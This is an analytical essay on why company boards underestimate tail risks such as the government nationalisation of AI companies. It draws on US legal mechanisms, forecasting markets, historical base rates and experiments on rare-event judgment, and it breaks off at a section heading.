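# Why company boards underestimate unlikely events such as the nationalisation of AI companies, and how scenario methods can help

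## What a board does and what nationalisation could mean for an AI company

Nationalisation means that a government takes ownership of all or most of a private company. Governments have nationalised railways, banks, oil companies and steelworks. In 2026 US officials, senators and AI executives openly discussed nationalising the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The board of directors would be responsible for such a company's response. It is a small group that appoints and oversees management and answers for the company's main decisions. A board might think a takeover too unlikely to plan for, might never have discussed it, or might know about the risk but have no plan. Nobody outside the AI companies has read their boards' minutes, so outsiders don't know whether these boards underestimate the risk.

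### What a board decides, and who chooses it

US company law gives the board the authority to run the company, and the board delegates most of that work to managers. Directors hire and dismiss the chief executive, set senior executives' pay, approve the strategy and the budget, and vote on large steps such as a merger or a new issue of shares. Managers do nearly everything else, including recruiting staff, building and selling products, signing contracts and dealing with officials. Suppose the Defense Department told an AI company to lift its restrictions on military use of a model. Managers would handle the discussions, but if the company could lose its independence by refusing, the board would decide whether to comply, sue or bargain.

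Most directors work part-time and meet a handful of times a year, so they rely heavily on managers for information. Managers write the papers that directors read before a meeting and usually compile the company's list of risks, which a committee of directors then reviews along with reports from auditors and lawyers. Directors can also add subjects to the agenda and hire their own advisers. But if no manager lists an event and no director asks about it, the board has no routine way of hearing about it.

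A charity called the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the business, OpenAI Group, and can replace any of them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. This power comes from special voting rights rather than the size of its shareholding, which was 26% after the company's reorganisation in October 2025, slightly less than Microsoft's.

At Anthropic, which first sold shares to the public in November 2026, a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). The trustees choose their own successors. Shareholders elect the other three directors, but a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of that vote, so the founders can fill those seats alone. Neither the Trust's special class of stock nor the founders' share carries any claim on profits, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*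 (2026). Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company but have no vote on general matters.

Unlike investors in an ordinary listed company, investors in OpenAI and Anthropic mostly cannot threaten to vote out a board that neglects a danger. So pressure on these boards to think about nationalisation has to come largely from the directors themselves, or from the Foundation, the Trust and the founders.

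### The forms of state control

A government can gain some control over an AI company in several ways short of owning it, and US law treats them very differently. The mildest is a government order, which requires the company to supply, change or withdraw a product but leaves it in private hands. To compel supply, a president would probably use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law for directing industry for national defence. The Act covers much more than weapons. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a general power of mobilisation whose application to AI "can be substantial".

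In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) examines what the Act would allow. The government can certainly require a company to fill its orders before anyone else's. The president can also make a company accept a contract, and can allocate goods and services on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary. Here the law is less clear, because presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

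In Rozenshtein's account, the main limit is the distinction between a product that a company already sells and a new one. Officials might demand Claude, Anthropic's model, without the contract terms that forbid its use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. They could argue that this is the same model on different terms, and Anthropic could answer that it sells no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government in that dispute. An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing such tasks would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product and forced retraining would raise free-speech questions that no court has settled. Congress also has to keep renewing the Act for the government to retain this power. The extension in force when Rozenshtein wrote ran through September 2026.

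An order to restrict or withdraw a product could come through export controls. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals inside the United States. Such a rule would affect work at home as well as sales abroad for an AI company with foreign customers and employees of many nationalities. But export law gives officials no general power over sales to Americans within the country.

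Orders also cost the government little. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property, but an order leaves shareholders with their shares. *TakeTok*, a comment in the *University of Chicago Legal Forum* on the TikTok ban, describes a neglected "national security principle" under which the government may regulate property for national defence without owing compensation. It is unclear how far courts would extend this principle to AI, and some orders would still conflict with the Constitution. A rule that forced developers to publish their trade secrets might well do so, as Musser argues in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (2026).

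The government can go a step further by taking a minority stake, which is less than half of the shares and sometimes comes with special voting rights. Harrell (2025), in *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, traced how the Trump administration acquired several in 2025. It used money from the CHIPS Act, which subsidises US chip factories, to take 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel. It arranged to take 15% of the mining company MP Materials, apparently under a part of the Defense Production Act meant for expanding production. It also let a Japanese firm buy U.S. Steel on the condition that the government received a "golden share", which gives it a say over matters such as moving jobs.

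Harrell found that almost no statute expressly authorises such stakes, and that the government relies on generous readings of broadly worded ones. The company's consent protects the practice from the courts, since a board that has just agreed to a deal is unlikely to sue over it. The need for consent is therefore the main limit on the practice, even where a company gives it under duress. Intel was in trouble and got its subsidies early in return for the shares. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sale, according to Zinner, and has no such need for public money. With a company like that, officials would have to use contracts, permits and licences as leverage, and Harrell expects somebody to sue if they do so regularly.

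Operational control means that the government runs a company or appoints those who do, whether or not it owns the company. The government could gain this control through a bargain in a crisis. Zinner puts Anthropic's long-term commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it for computing. If revenue fell short, the government could guarantee some of those payments in exchange for seats on the board. As with a minority stake, the company would have to agree. A president could also try to take control by decree. President Truman did so with the steel mills in 1952, but the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful, so a president who acts without Congress starts from a weak position.

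A government could also try to take only the special stock through which the Trust and the founders can choose Anthropic's whole board. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) examines this option. Because the stock has no economic value, the government would control the company but own almost none of its worth. Compensation would probably not be zero, because control is worth something, but it might fall far below the $1.4 trillion valuation at which Anthropic hoped to sell shares. No government has proposed this approach, which Porcaro calls novel and expects a court might view sceptically.

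Nationalisation is the most severe form of government control and, in principle, the simplest. Congress passes a law and the government pays for the shares. Porcaro gives the example of a company with 100 million shares at $2 each. The government could take all of them for $200 million, or 51% for $102 million, which would be enough to hire and fire the directors. At Anthropic's target valuation, a 51% stake would cost more than $700 billion. Even with that stake, the government could not be sure of choosing any of the directors unless it also took the special stock or Congress overrode the company's charter.

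The main limits on nationalising an AI company are the price and the need for a statute. A law that tried to avoid paying would face a constitutional challenge. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take half the stock of the major AI companies. *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, argued that this would violate the Takings Clause. An agency also could not nationalise a company on its own, because a 1945 act that Harrell cites lets an agency acquire a corporation to do the agency's work only if a law authorises it.

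### Why control need not mean ownership

"Soft nationalisation" is a process in which the government adds one partial control after another without buying the company. The argument for expecting this is that a government is likely to want AI for cyber operations and weapons development, and to keep the technology from rivals, but has little use for a consumer chatbot business. Taking ownership would mean acquiring the whole business, paying compensation and facing a long fight in Congress and the courts. At Google or Microsoft, it would also mean separating the AI division from a company that has built its plans around it. Reporting duties, security clearances, officials in oversight roles and limits on customers could give the government the control it needs with much less expense and difficulty.

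The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how government control of AI companies is likely to grow. First, the government requires reports and tests of new models. Then it gains a say over who may use a model and when the company may release it. Later, companies develop classified systems and the state directs some of their capacity. The government seizes a company only in a crisis or when everything else has failed. On this view, the thing to watch is who decides on a model's release. In 2026, for example, the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 without changing the company's ownership.

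This reasoning is weakest in an emergency. High cost, legal delay and political resistance deter a mildly worried government, but one that believed a private company was about to build something decisive for national survival might accept all three, and might move faster than the staged account implies. The reasoning still shows that directors can infer very little from a low probability of nationalisation about their chance of losing control by other means.

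Some people doubt that nationalisation would work. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* argues that there is no written recipe for a leading model. Its author, jhallard, writes as someone who spent a few years on the technical side of a leading AI company. Much of what matters, jhallard says, is tacit knowledge, held in people's heads and in their habits of working together, which officials cannot seize. Staff could also leave easily, because California does not enforce agreements that bar them from joining a competitor and many of the key researchers are already rich. In jhallard's imagined takeover, the company declines gradually. People stop working late and a few senior researchers resign. Those who stay spend their time reorganising, investors and customers leave, and the government ends up in control of a company that has fallen behind.

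That is a thought experiment, and there has been no takeover of an AI company to check it against. Its author also points out that the protection may not last. AI companies are trying hard to automate their own research, and a company that depends on fifteen executives is much easier to coerce than one that depends on two hundred irreplaceable researchers. The objection is also narrower than it first seems, because resignations can keep a seized company from building its next model but cannot stop officials from shutting down the current one or using the copy already on the servers. Staff loyalty should also reassure a board only if the government sees the problem. If officials don't see it, they may seize the company anyway and destroy more of its value in the process.

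### Expected loss, and three meanings of "underestimate"

Nationalisation of an AI company is a tail scenario, meaning a possible course of events that people judge unlikely but that would drastically change a company's position. A board can compare it with more likely problems by expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss if it happens. For example, the board of an imaginary AI company worth $1,000 billion estimates a 2% chance, over five years, of a nationalisation that costs shareholders 40% of that value. It also estimates a 50% chance of losing a contract worth $2 billion.

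- Nationalisation: 0.02 × $400 billion = $8 billion
- Lost contract: 0.50 × $2 billion = $1 billion

The takeover is 25 times less likely, but its expected loss is eight times greater. If the board had put its probability at 0.2% instead of 2%, the expected loss from a takeover would be $0.8 billion, and the contract would look like the bigger worry. Few people have much intuitive sense of the difference between those two percentages, even though it determines which risk ranks higher.

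The calculation is incomplete. Full compensation could spare shareholders most of their loss, but the company would still lose its independence. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, so their boards have reason to count loss of control as a harm in itself. The value of precautions depends on how much of the $8 billion loss they would prevent. If preparation would reduce the damage by a twentieth, it is worth at most $400 million.

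A board can underestimate an event by giving it too low a probability. To show this, a researcher needs to compare the board's own number with a benchmark, such as the record of past takeovers or the estimates of forecasters with a good history. A single outcome is weak evidence, since an event with a 2% chance sometimes happens. The event also has to be defined, because "under 1%" might be right for nationalisation and badly wrong for a government order. The remedy is better estimation, with practice at checking old forecasts against what happened.

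A board that has never considered nationalisation has no probability estimate to correct, so better arithmetic won't help it. It needs a method or a person to raise the possibility. The evidence of whether a board has considered it would be in agendas, minutes and lists of risks, which companies keep private. Public documents are a poor substitute, because a company may leave nationalisation out of a securities filing even when its directors have discussed it at length.

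Finally, directors may discuss a government takeover, give it a sensible probability, and do nothing. Minutes would record only the discussion, so a researcher would have to check whether preparations followed, such as a budget, a named person in charge, legal advice, a rehearsal, or a decision about which demands the company would refuse. A lack of preparation is not always a mistake, since the board may have looked and found no affordable step that would help. Where useful steps do exist, a more accurate forecast will not by itself make directors take them. They also need a reason to act, a deadline, and probably some practice at making the decision before an official is waiting for an answer.

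## What forecasters say about a government takeover

A board could compare its own estimate with those from forecasting websites, betting exchanges and one expert workshop, which range from 4% to 78% for various kinds of government takeover. Much of that spread comes from wording, since some forecasters estimated the chance of government ownership and others the chance of some looser kind of control. The rest comes from betting markets with little trading and from disagreement among forecasters.

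### The published forecasts

*Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) is a question on Metaculus, a website where anyone can post a probability. It covers AI "projects" as well as companies and runs to the end of 2028. The forecast was 20% in November 2025, with 82 forecasters, and 23% by June 2026, with 111.

Kalshi is an exchange where people bet real money on events. One of its contracts pays $1 if the government takes "operational control of any private AI company or project" before 2030, so its price in cents serves as a probability in per cent. According to websites that track betting markets, the price was 37 cents on 18 March 2026 (PredictMarketCap) and 40 cents in June (Octagon AI).

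Manifold works similarly but with play money. In September 2025, traders on its question *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* gave a 47% chance of "hard nationalization" of at least one leading AI company by 2030, and a 78% chance of "soft nationalization". For OpenAI alone the figures were 21% and 49%, and for Anthropic 25% and 50%. On another Manifold question, *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029*, traders gave a 23% chance that the government would take "ownership or control" of a major AI laboratory.

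The most careful exercise produced one of the lowest estimates. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, by Anderson-Samways and Delaney, describes a workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. Participants were asked to assume that somebody in the United States builds an AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold by the end of 2035. They estimated the chance that the system would come from a government-led project, in which the government decides when development starts and stops and acquires the finished model. The average answer was 34%, made up of a consortium of several labs (14%), a contract with one company (9%), a government lab (4%), nationalisation (4%) and legal compulsion of one company (3%).

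Anderson-Samways and Delaney defined nationalisation narrowly, so the 4% covers only cases in which a private company starts the project and a government lab finishes it. The definition excludes takeovers after a model is finished, although two participants thought officials were more likely to nationalise a company then, having seen impressive results. Takeovers before the final project began were counted under "government lab". The figure is also conditional on somebody building such a system in the United States by 2035, so it is not a forecast of nationalisation in general.

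### Converting to a yearly probability

These forecasts have different deadlines, so comparing them takes a conversion. Let P be the probability that the event happens within T years, and p the probability that it happens in any one year if it has not happened already. If p stays the same, the chance of getting through all T years without the event is (1 − p)^T, which must equal 1 − P. Solving for p gives:

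p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

The 20% estimate from November 2025 covers just over three years, which works out at about 7% a year. Kalshi's 40% covers about three and a half years, which works out at 13% to 14% a year. This is higher than the 11% from dividing 40% by 3.5, because a company can be taken over in a later year only if it was not taken over in an earlier one.

| Forecast | Event | Deadline | Probability | Per year |
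|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, November 2025 | Control of any US AI company or project | End of 2028 | 20% | 7% |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | The same | End of 2028 | 23% | 10% |
| Kalshi, June 2026 | Operational control of any private AI company or project | End of 2029 | 40% | 13–14% |
| Manifold, September 2025 | Ownership or control of a major AI laboratory | End of 2028 | 23% | 8% |
| Manifold, September 2025 | "Hard nationalization" of any leading AI company | End of 2029 | 47% | 14% |
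| Manifold, September 2025 | "Soft nationalization" of any leading AI company | End of 2029 | 78% | 30% |

Converting forecasts to a constant yearly risk is a simplification, since most of the danger could fall within a few months if there were a war or a sudden jump in AI capabilities. But it helps to separate changes of opinion from the passing of time. The Motley Fool's *Will Trump Nationalize SpaceX?* reported that betting odds on the nationalisation of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, fell from about 11% in August 2025 to about 4% in July 2026. This fall can be explained by the shorter time left before the January 2027 deadline. The first figure covered 17 months and the second about six, and both come to roughly 8% a year. The Metaculus figure rose as its deadline got closer, so those forecasters had become more worried.

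### Why the numbers disagree

A forecast that covers any company overstates the risk to a particular one. On Manifold, the probability that OpenAI would undergo hard nationalisation was less than half the probability that at least one leading company would. The Kalshi contract would presumably pay out if the government took over a small military start-up, but OpenAI's directors could learn little about their own position from such a takeover.

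The definitions also differ in how much control they require. Manifold's definition of "hard nationalization" requires the government to have majority ownership with voting rights, or comprehensive control of the company. The "soft" version requires at least one control from each of two groups, out of management, operations and finance. Permanent government liaisons with broad oversight powers, combined with unusually strict federal cybersecurity rules, would qualify, even if shareholders still owned the whole company and its own directors still ran it.

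Senator Sanders's plan to take half the stock of the major AI companies is far more drastic, but it might not qualify under either definition. Exactly half is not a majority, so the plan would fail the ownership test for hard nationalisation. On its own, it would meet only the financial group of criteria in the soft definition. A director who relied on the 47% or the 78% without reading these definitions could badly misjudge what traders were betting on.

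Wording doesn't explain all the differences between these forecasts. "Ownership or control" of a major laboratory should be an easier condition to meet than hard nationalisation, yet in the same month Manifold's traders gave it half the probability they gave hard nationalisation. The question on hard nationalisation runs for an extra year and covers more companies, which accounts for some of the gap. The rest may be noise. Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024) used the same definitions of hard and soft nationalisation. In October 2025 it showed 75% for the soft version, from just three forecasters.

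The real-money markets are also thinly traded. Only 419 of the Kalshi contracts had been traded when the price was 40 cents, and at $1 each they would pay out $419 in total. In April 2026 the price fell from 43 cents to 34 and returned to 43 two days later. Octagon AI found no news to explain either move, and in a market this small one person with a modest sum could have caused both.

News can move such markets even further. On 5 June 2026, President Trump told reporters that making the public partners in the AI companies would be "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Around then, the odds that the government would take a stake in OpenAI before 2027 rose from 18% to 64% in three days, according to Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence*. In July, contracts on the exchange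 Polymarket stood at 16% for OpenAI and 20% for Anthropic, each on about $1,000 of trading, according to Accrue's *Which companies will the US take a stake in*. A board that checked the odds for OpenAI in both months would have found them four times as high in June as in July.

Long deadlines make it harder for well-informed traders to correct a price. Suppose a trader thinks the true chance of operational control before 2030 is 30%. On Kalshi, a contract that pays $1 if no takeover happens cost 62 cents. The trader expects to get back 70 cents, a gain of 13% over three and a half years. That is about 3.5% a year, before fees and any interest the exchange pays, so few people would bother.

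Forecasters on open websites choose their own questions, and people who expect governments to intervene in AI may be keener to answer this one. The workshop invited a balanced group, but participants still disagreed. Policy experts gave a government-led project a 40% chance on average, and professional forecasters gave it 28%. Anderson-Samways and Delaney also found that discussion barely changed anyone's forecast, and participants' individual 90% ranges ran from 11% to 61% on average. None of these forecasts has reached its deadline, so nobody can check their calibration yet.

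### What the record suggests

Base rates provide a check that depends less on opinion. Anderson-Samways and Delaney gave their participants a list of 35 past US innovations in five groups and recorded which came from government-led projects. The government-led share was 23% for earlier AI systems, 40% for general-purpose technologies such as the computer, 57% for technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses, 63% for ambitious scientific projects and 78% for very expensive ones. Advanced AI arguably belongs in all five groups. Weighting them equally gives 59%, far above the 34% the participants settled on.

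Forecasters have good reasons to put the likelihood of government involvement below the historical rate. One participant noted that government-led projects have been rarer since the Cold War, and today's government labs are far behind the AI companies in talent and computing power. The most relevant group, past AI systems, also has the lowest share. Still, eight of the eleven participants raised their overall estimates because of the historical data, so their initial estimates had been below the historical rate.

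Most of the government-led projects were consortia or private contracts, and none involved nationalisation in the workshop's sense. With no nationalisations in 35 cases, the natural estimate is close to zero, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest rate. If the true rate were 8%, 35 independent cases would still include no nationalisations about one time in twenty. The record is therefore reasonably consistent with both the workshop's 4% and a rate of 1%.

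Minority stakes have a very different record. Seventeen months into Trump's second term, the government had bought into 28 companies, half of them listed on a stock exchange (The Fulcrum, *Trump’s State Capitalism Marks a Radical Break in U.S. Policy*). The count had reached 34 deals by 2 October 2026 (Smitson, 2026, *Trump Administration's Equity Portfolio Reaches 34 Deals*) and 40 three weeks later (DeHaven, 2026, *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40*). In November, *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) also reported 40 companies, in industries from chips and critical minerals to quantum computers and nuclear energy.

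The later counts come from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the purchases. Its *Government Ownership Dashboard* tracks every deal the government has announced, so the tally may include some that have not closed. It also doesn't show what share of companies the deals represent. Fourteen listed companies is well under 1% of the several thousand on US exchanges, but the government has concentrated on industries it considers strategic, including AI.

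The size of the AI companies is a better reason to doubt that the pattern will extend to them. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) reported the programme's total in July. That sum would have bought about 2% of Anthropic at the valuation it sought. But Trump has not ruled out buying a stake in the AI companies. He told TIME magazine, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

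### Which forms of control are still unlikely

One argument against full nationalisation is the size of the AI industry. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on how the US government might come to control AI, cites more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants. It calls comparisons with the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, "unrealistic and reductive". Workshop participants added that the public and lobbyists would probably object, that staff might resign, and that officials might fear stifling innovation. Full nationalisation would also be expensive and require legislation.

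These arguments are also weakest in an emergency. One workshop participant said the main reason to expect nationalisation was the possibility of a sudden disaster. Another replied that the government follows the companies' progress closely enough to avoid such a surprise.

On balance, the probability that a particular AI company will be nationalised within the next few years is still low. An estimate of a few per cent is consistent with the workshop and the historical record. It is also close to the 6% that Manifold's traders gave in December 2025 on *Will SpaceX be nationalized during Trump's second term?*, which required a majority stake or full control. The main exceptions are Manifold's figures of 21% for OpenAI and 25% for Anthropic.

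It is harder to say whether government operational control counts as unlikely. The chance that it happens to at least one company by 2030 is 40%, only somewhat less likely than not, but that figure is based on very little money, and the chance for one named company must be lower. Minority stakes can no longer be called unlikely, given how many the government has taken in other strategic industries. Government orders and conditions on how a company works can't be called unlikely either. In October 2025, Metaculus showed a 36% chance that the government would require security clearances for lead researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic before 2028.

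A board that put the probability of nationalisation at 1% would therefore be below most of these forecasts, but nobody could show that it was wrong. The same estimate for losing control by any route would be much harder to justify. No AI company has published its board's estimate of either probability, so outsiders cannot compare them with the forecasts.

For some decisions, the disagreement between forecasters matters little. For the imaginary company whose shareholders would lose $400 billion in a takeover, the expected loss is $4 billion if the probability of a takeover is 1%, $16 billion if it is 4% and $84 billion if it is 21%. All three exceed the $1 billion expected loss from the contract. Nationalisation would be the smaller expected loss only if its probability over five years were below 0.25%, and all the published forecasts are well above that.

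## Experiments on rare events, plans and group discussion

A board that accepts one of the published forecasts must still decide how much weight to give a probability of a few per cent. Psychologists have studied this using lotteries, insurance auctions, car faults and medical cases. Two of their best-known findings seem to conflict. People give an unlikely event too much weight when they read its probability, but too little when they judge it from experience. The experiments on lists, plans and group discussion have more consistent results and are closer to the work a board does.

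### Reading the odds and learning them from experience

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky asked 72 people to choose between a certain loss of 5 Israeli pounds and a 1-in-1,000 risk of losing 5,000. Both options lose 5 pounds on average, but 83% chose the certain loss, as people do when they buy insurance. When the amounts were gains, 72% chose the gamble, as people do when they buy a lottery ticket. In both cases they chose as if 1 in 1,000 were a bigger chance than it is.

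Kahneman and Tversky used the term "decision weight" for the influence that a probability has on a choice. A weight is different from a belief, because someone can know that a risk is 2% and still act as if it were larger. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) later proposed a formula for the weight w of a loss with probability p:

w(p) = p^0.69 / [p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69]^(1/0.69)

A 2% risk gets a weight of about 0.06, three times its probability, while a 0.2% risk gets about 0.013. The first risk is therefore ten times as likely as the second but gets less than five times the weight. These weights are rough because they depend on a parameter, 0.69, estimated from the choices of 25 graduate students. The general pattern is much better supported. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) repeated the 1979 questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries and got the same results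 for 94% of the questions, though the effects were somewhat weaker.

On this evidence alone, directors who read that nationalisation had a 2% chance would be likely to prepare too much for it. But in most of life nobody supplies the odds. In 2004 Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave six choices between gambles to 100 students at the Technion, a university in Haifa, with each student facing three of them. Half the students read the odds on a screen. The other half saw two buttons, and each press showed them one outcome drawn at random. They could press as often as they liked before choosing which button to play for real money. Four of the choices came out like this:

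| Choice | Option | Chosen by those who read the odds | Chosen by those who pressed buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 for certain, or take a 10% risk of losing 32 | Certain loss | 64% | 28% |
| Gain 3 for certain, or take a 10% chance of gaining 32 | Gamble | 48% | 20% |
| Gain 3 for certain, or take an 80% chance of gaining 4 | Gamble | 36% | 88% |
| Take a 25% chance of gaining 3, or a 2.5% chance of gaining 32 | The 2.5% chance | 64% | 12% |

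The first choice most resembles a decision about precautions, because accepting a small certain loss removes the risk of a large one. Most students who read the odds accepted the small loss, while most who learned from experience did not. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

The main reason is that the students stopped pressing too early. They pressed the two buttons a median of 15 times in total, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability implied. In the second choice in the table, 18 of the 25 students never saw the gain of 32. Students chose the option with a rare bad outcome 92% of the time when that outcome had turned up less often than expected, compared with 50% of the time when it had turned up at least as often as expected.

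People who draw small samples are more likely to see a rare event too seldom than too often. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a gamble in which an event has a 10% chance of occurring on each draw. The event comes up twice per person on average, but 392 people would see it once or never, 285 would see it exactly twice, and 323 would see it more often. The average is still two because a few people see the event many times.

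The same arithmetic applies to a director's career. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening each year. The probability that a director with ten years' service has never seen it is:

(1 − 0.05)^10 ≈ 0.60

Six in ten such directors would have no experience of an event that happens, on average, once in twenty years. For the imaginary AI company with a 2% risk of nationalisation over five years, 96% of directors (0.98 × 0.98) would see no takeover in a decade. A decade without a takeover is therefore almost no evidence of whether the five-year risk is 2% or 0.2%.

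A whole board has more experience to draw on than one director, but perhaps not much more. If seven directors had each spent ten years at unconnected companies, the chance that none had seen the 5% event would fall to about 3%. But directors who have spent those years in the same industry, under the same few governments, have seen many of the same things, so together they have much less than 70 years of independent experience.

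Later experiments found a smaller effect than the first one. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined 80 data sets in which 4,400 participants had made about 45,000 choices from experience. The average gap between learning from description and learning from experience was 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure. In 36% of trials where participants decided when to stop sampling, they missed at least one possible outcome. Unrepresentative samples were the largest cause of the gap, but among people whose samples closely matched the true odds, a gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data to check.

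Wulff and colleagues also found that the gap was about 20 points when one option was safe. When both options were risky, it nearly disappeared on one measure and shrank considerably on the other. This weakens the comparison with a board, which usually has no safe option. Legal advice and a rehearsal would cost money and still leave some danger of a takeover.

Directors of an AI company can learn about the risk of a government takeover from forecasts, which might put it at 20% or 40%, and from their own careers, in which no American government has seized a technology company. Research on natural hazards suggests that experience may influence them more. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a 1962 study in which Kates found that people living on flood plains treated recent floods as the upper limit of what they needed to worry about, and had trouble imagining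 a flood that had never occurred. If AI directors think the same way, the worst event they plan for could be a temporary restriction on a model.

Vivid news has the opposite effect. Slovic and colleagues report experiments in which students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many Americans died each year from 41 causes. They overestimated rare and dramatic causes such as tornadoes and botulism. They thought homicide killed about as many people as stroke, though stroke killed about 11 times as many. Their errors closely matched newspaper coverage, although newspapers may also choose stories that readers already care about. A director who followed the news about nationalising AI companies in 2026 could easily have overestimated the risk. These experiments therefore don't settle whether an AI company's board would underestimate or overestimate it.

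### Causes missing from a list

The evidence is clearer for events that nobody has listed. In a 1978 experiment described by Slovic and colleagues, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed students a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. The tree covered reasons why a car might not start. They asked the students to imagine 100 delayed trips and divide them among the causes.

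One group saw a tree with six branches and a seventh labelled "All Other Problems", to which it assigned 7.8% of failures. Another group saw the tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. Failures from those branches now belonged under "other", so its share should have risen to 46.8%, but it only doubled. The students assigned most of these failures to the causes still listed.

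When the researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who had an average of about 15 years' experience, the mechanics were barely better than the students at noticing the gaps. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) report in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* that people also rated a tree with half the causes missing as about as complete as the full one. In a follow-up experiment, people who saw a shortened tree thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start.

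*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* found that participants underestimated the causes missing from a diagram mainly because those causes did not come to mind. Unclear categories made the mistake worse. Participants could also have reasonably assumed that anything an expert left out of a diagram of the main causes didn't matter much. The paper tested this explanation by varying how credible the story behind the diagram was. Participants did have clear ideas about what a credible fault tree should contain, but this did not account for their mistake.

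A company's list of risks works much like a fault tree. Managers draw it up, and directors judge whether it is complete. Suppose an AI company's list has entries for competition, cyberattacks, the loss of key staff and "other political risks". Directors would probably put too little probability on the last entry, and they might not notice that nationalisation was missing. Years in business might not prevent these errors, given the mechanics' results. Unlike the participants, though, directors can ask someone else to check the list.

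Giving a cause its own branch makes it seem more important. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's full paper, *Fault Trees* (reprinted in 2012), reports that people thought a group of causes mattered more when they saw it as two branches instead of one. Tversky and Koehler developed a general account of such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. If s(H) is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for a description H, and s(A) is the strength for its alternative A, the judged probability of H is:

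P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

Suppose a director considers the phrase "the government takes control of the company" and finds 1 unit of evidence for it and 19 against. The judged probability is 1/20, or 5%. Then someone unpacks the phrase into nationalisation, a minority stake with special voting rights, seats on the board in return for a rescue, and a seizure by decree. Each brings some evidence to mind, and the total evidence for a takeover rises to 2 units. If the evidence against stays at 19, the judged probability rises to 2/21, or 9.5%, even though the facts are the same.

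Doctors make this kind of error too. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a short description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the probability of two named diagnoses and of "none of the above", and gave the last category 50%. The other half saw the same two diagnoses, three more by name, and "none of the above". They gave the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these cover the same illnesses as the first group's "none of the above".

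Their next experiment gave 52 doctors in Tel Aviv the case of a man who had had a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. Exactly one of these outcomes had to happen, so the four averages should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 164%. When there were only two possibilities, dying in hospital or surviving the stay, medical students' average answers added up to 99%. So the error comes from leaving the alternatives vague, not from a general tendency to exaggerate whatever a question asks about.

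The wording also changed people's decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 148 medical students whether to order a brain scan for a patient with a fever and a headache. Some read that many diagnoses were possible, including sinusitis. Others read the same sentence with four more serious conditions added. The longer list raised the share who ordered the scan from 20% to 32%.

A board could therefore take nationalisation more seriously if someone described the routes to it, but that would not make its estimate more accurate. The doctors in Tel Aviv overestimated the published frequency of every outcome they considered. Scenarios can inflate probabilities in the same way, because they describe one route in detail. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. For an AI company, this would mean also describing the ways it could stay independent. Congress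 might refuse to pay, the courts might block a seizure, or officials might get what they wanted through a contract. *Support Theory* predicts that such a list would bring the estimate back down.

### Tiny probabilities and insurance

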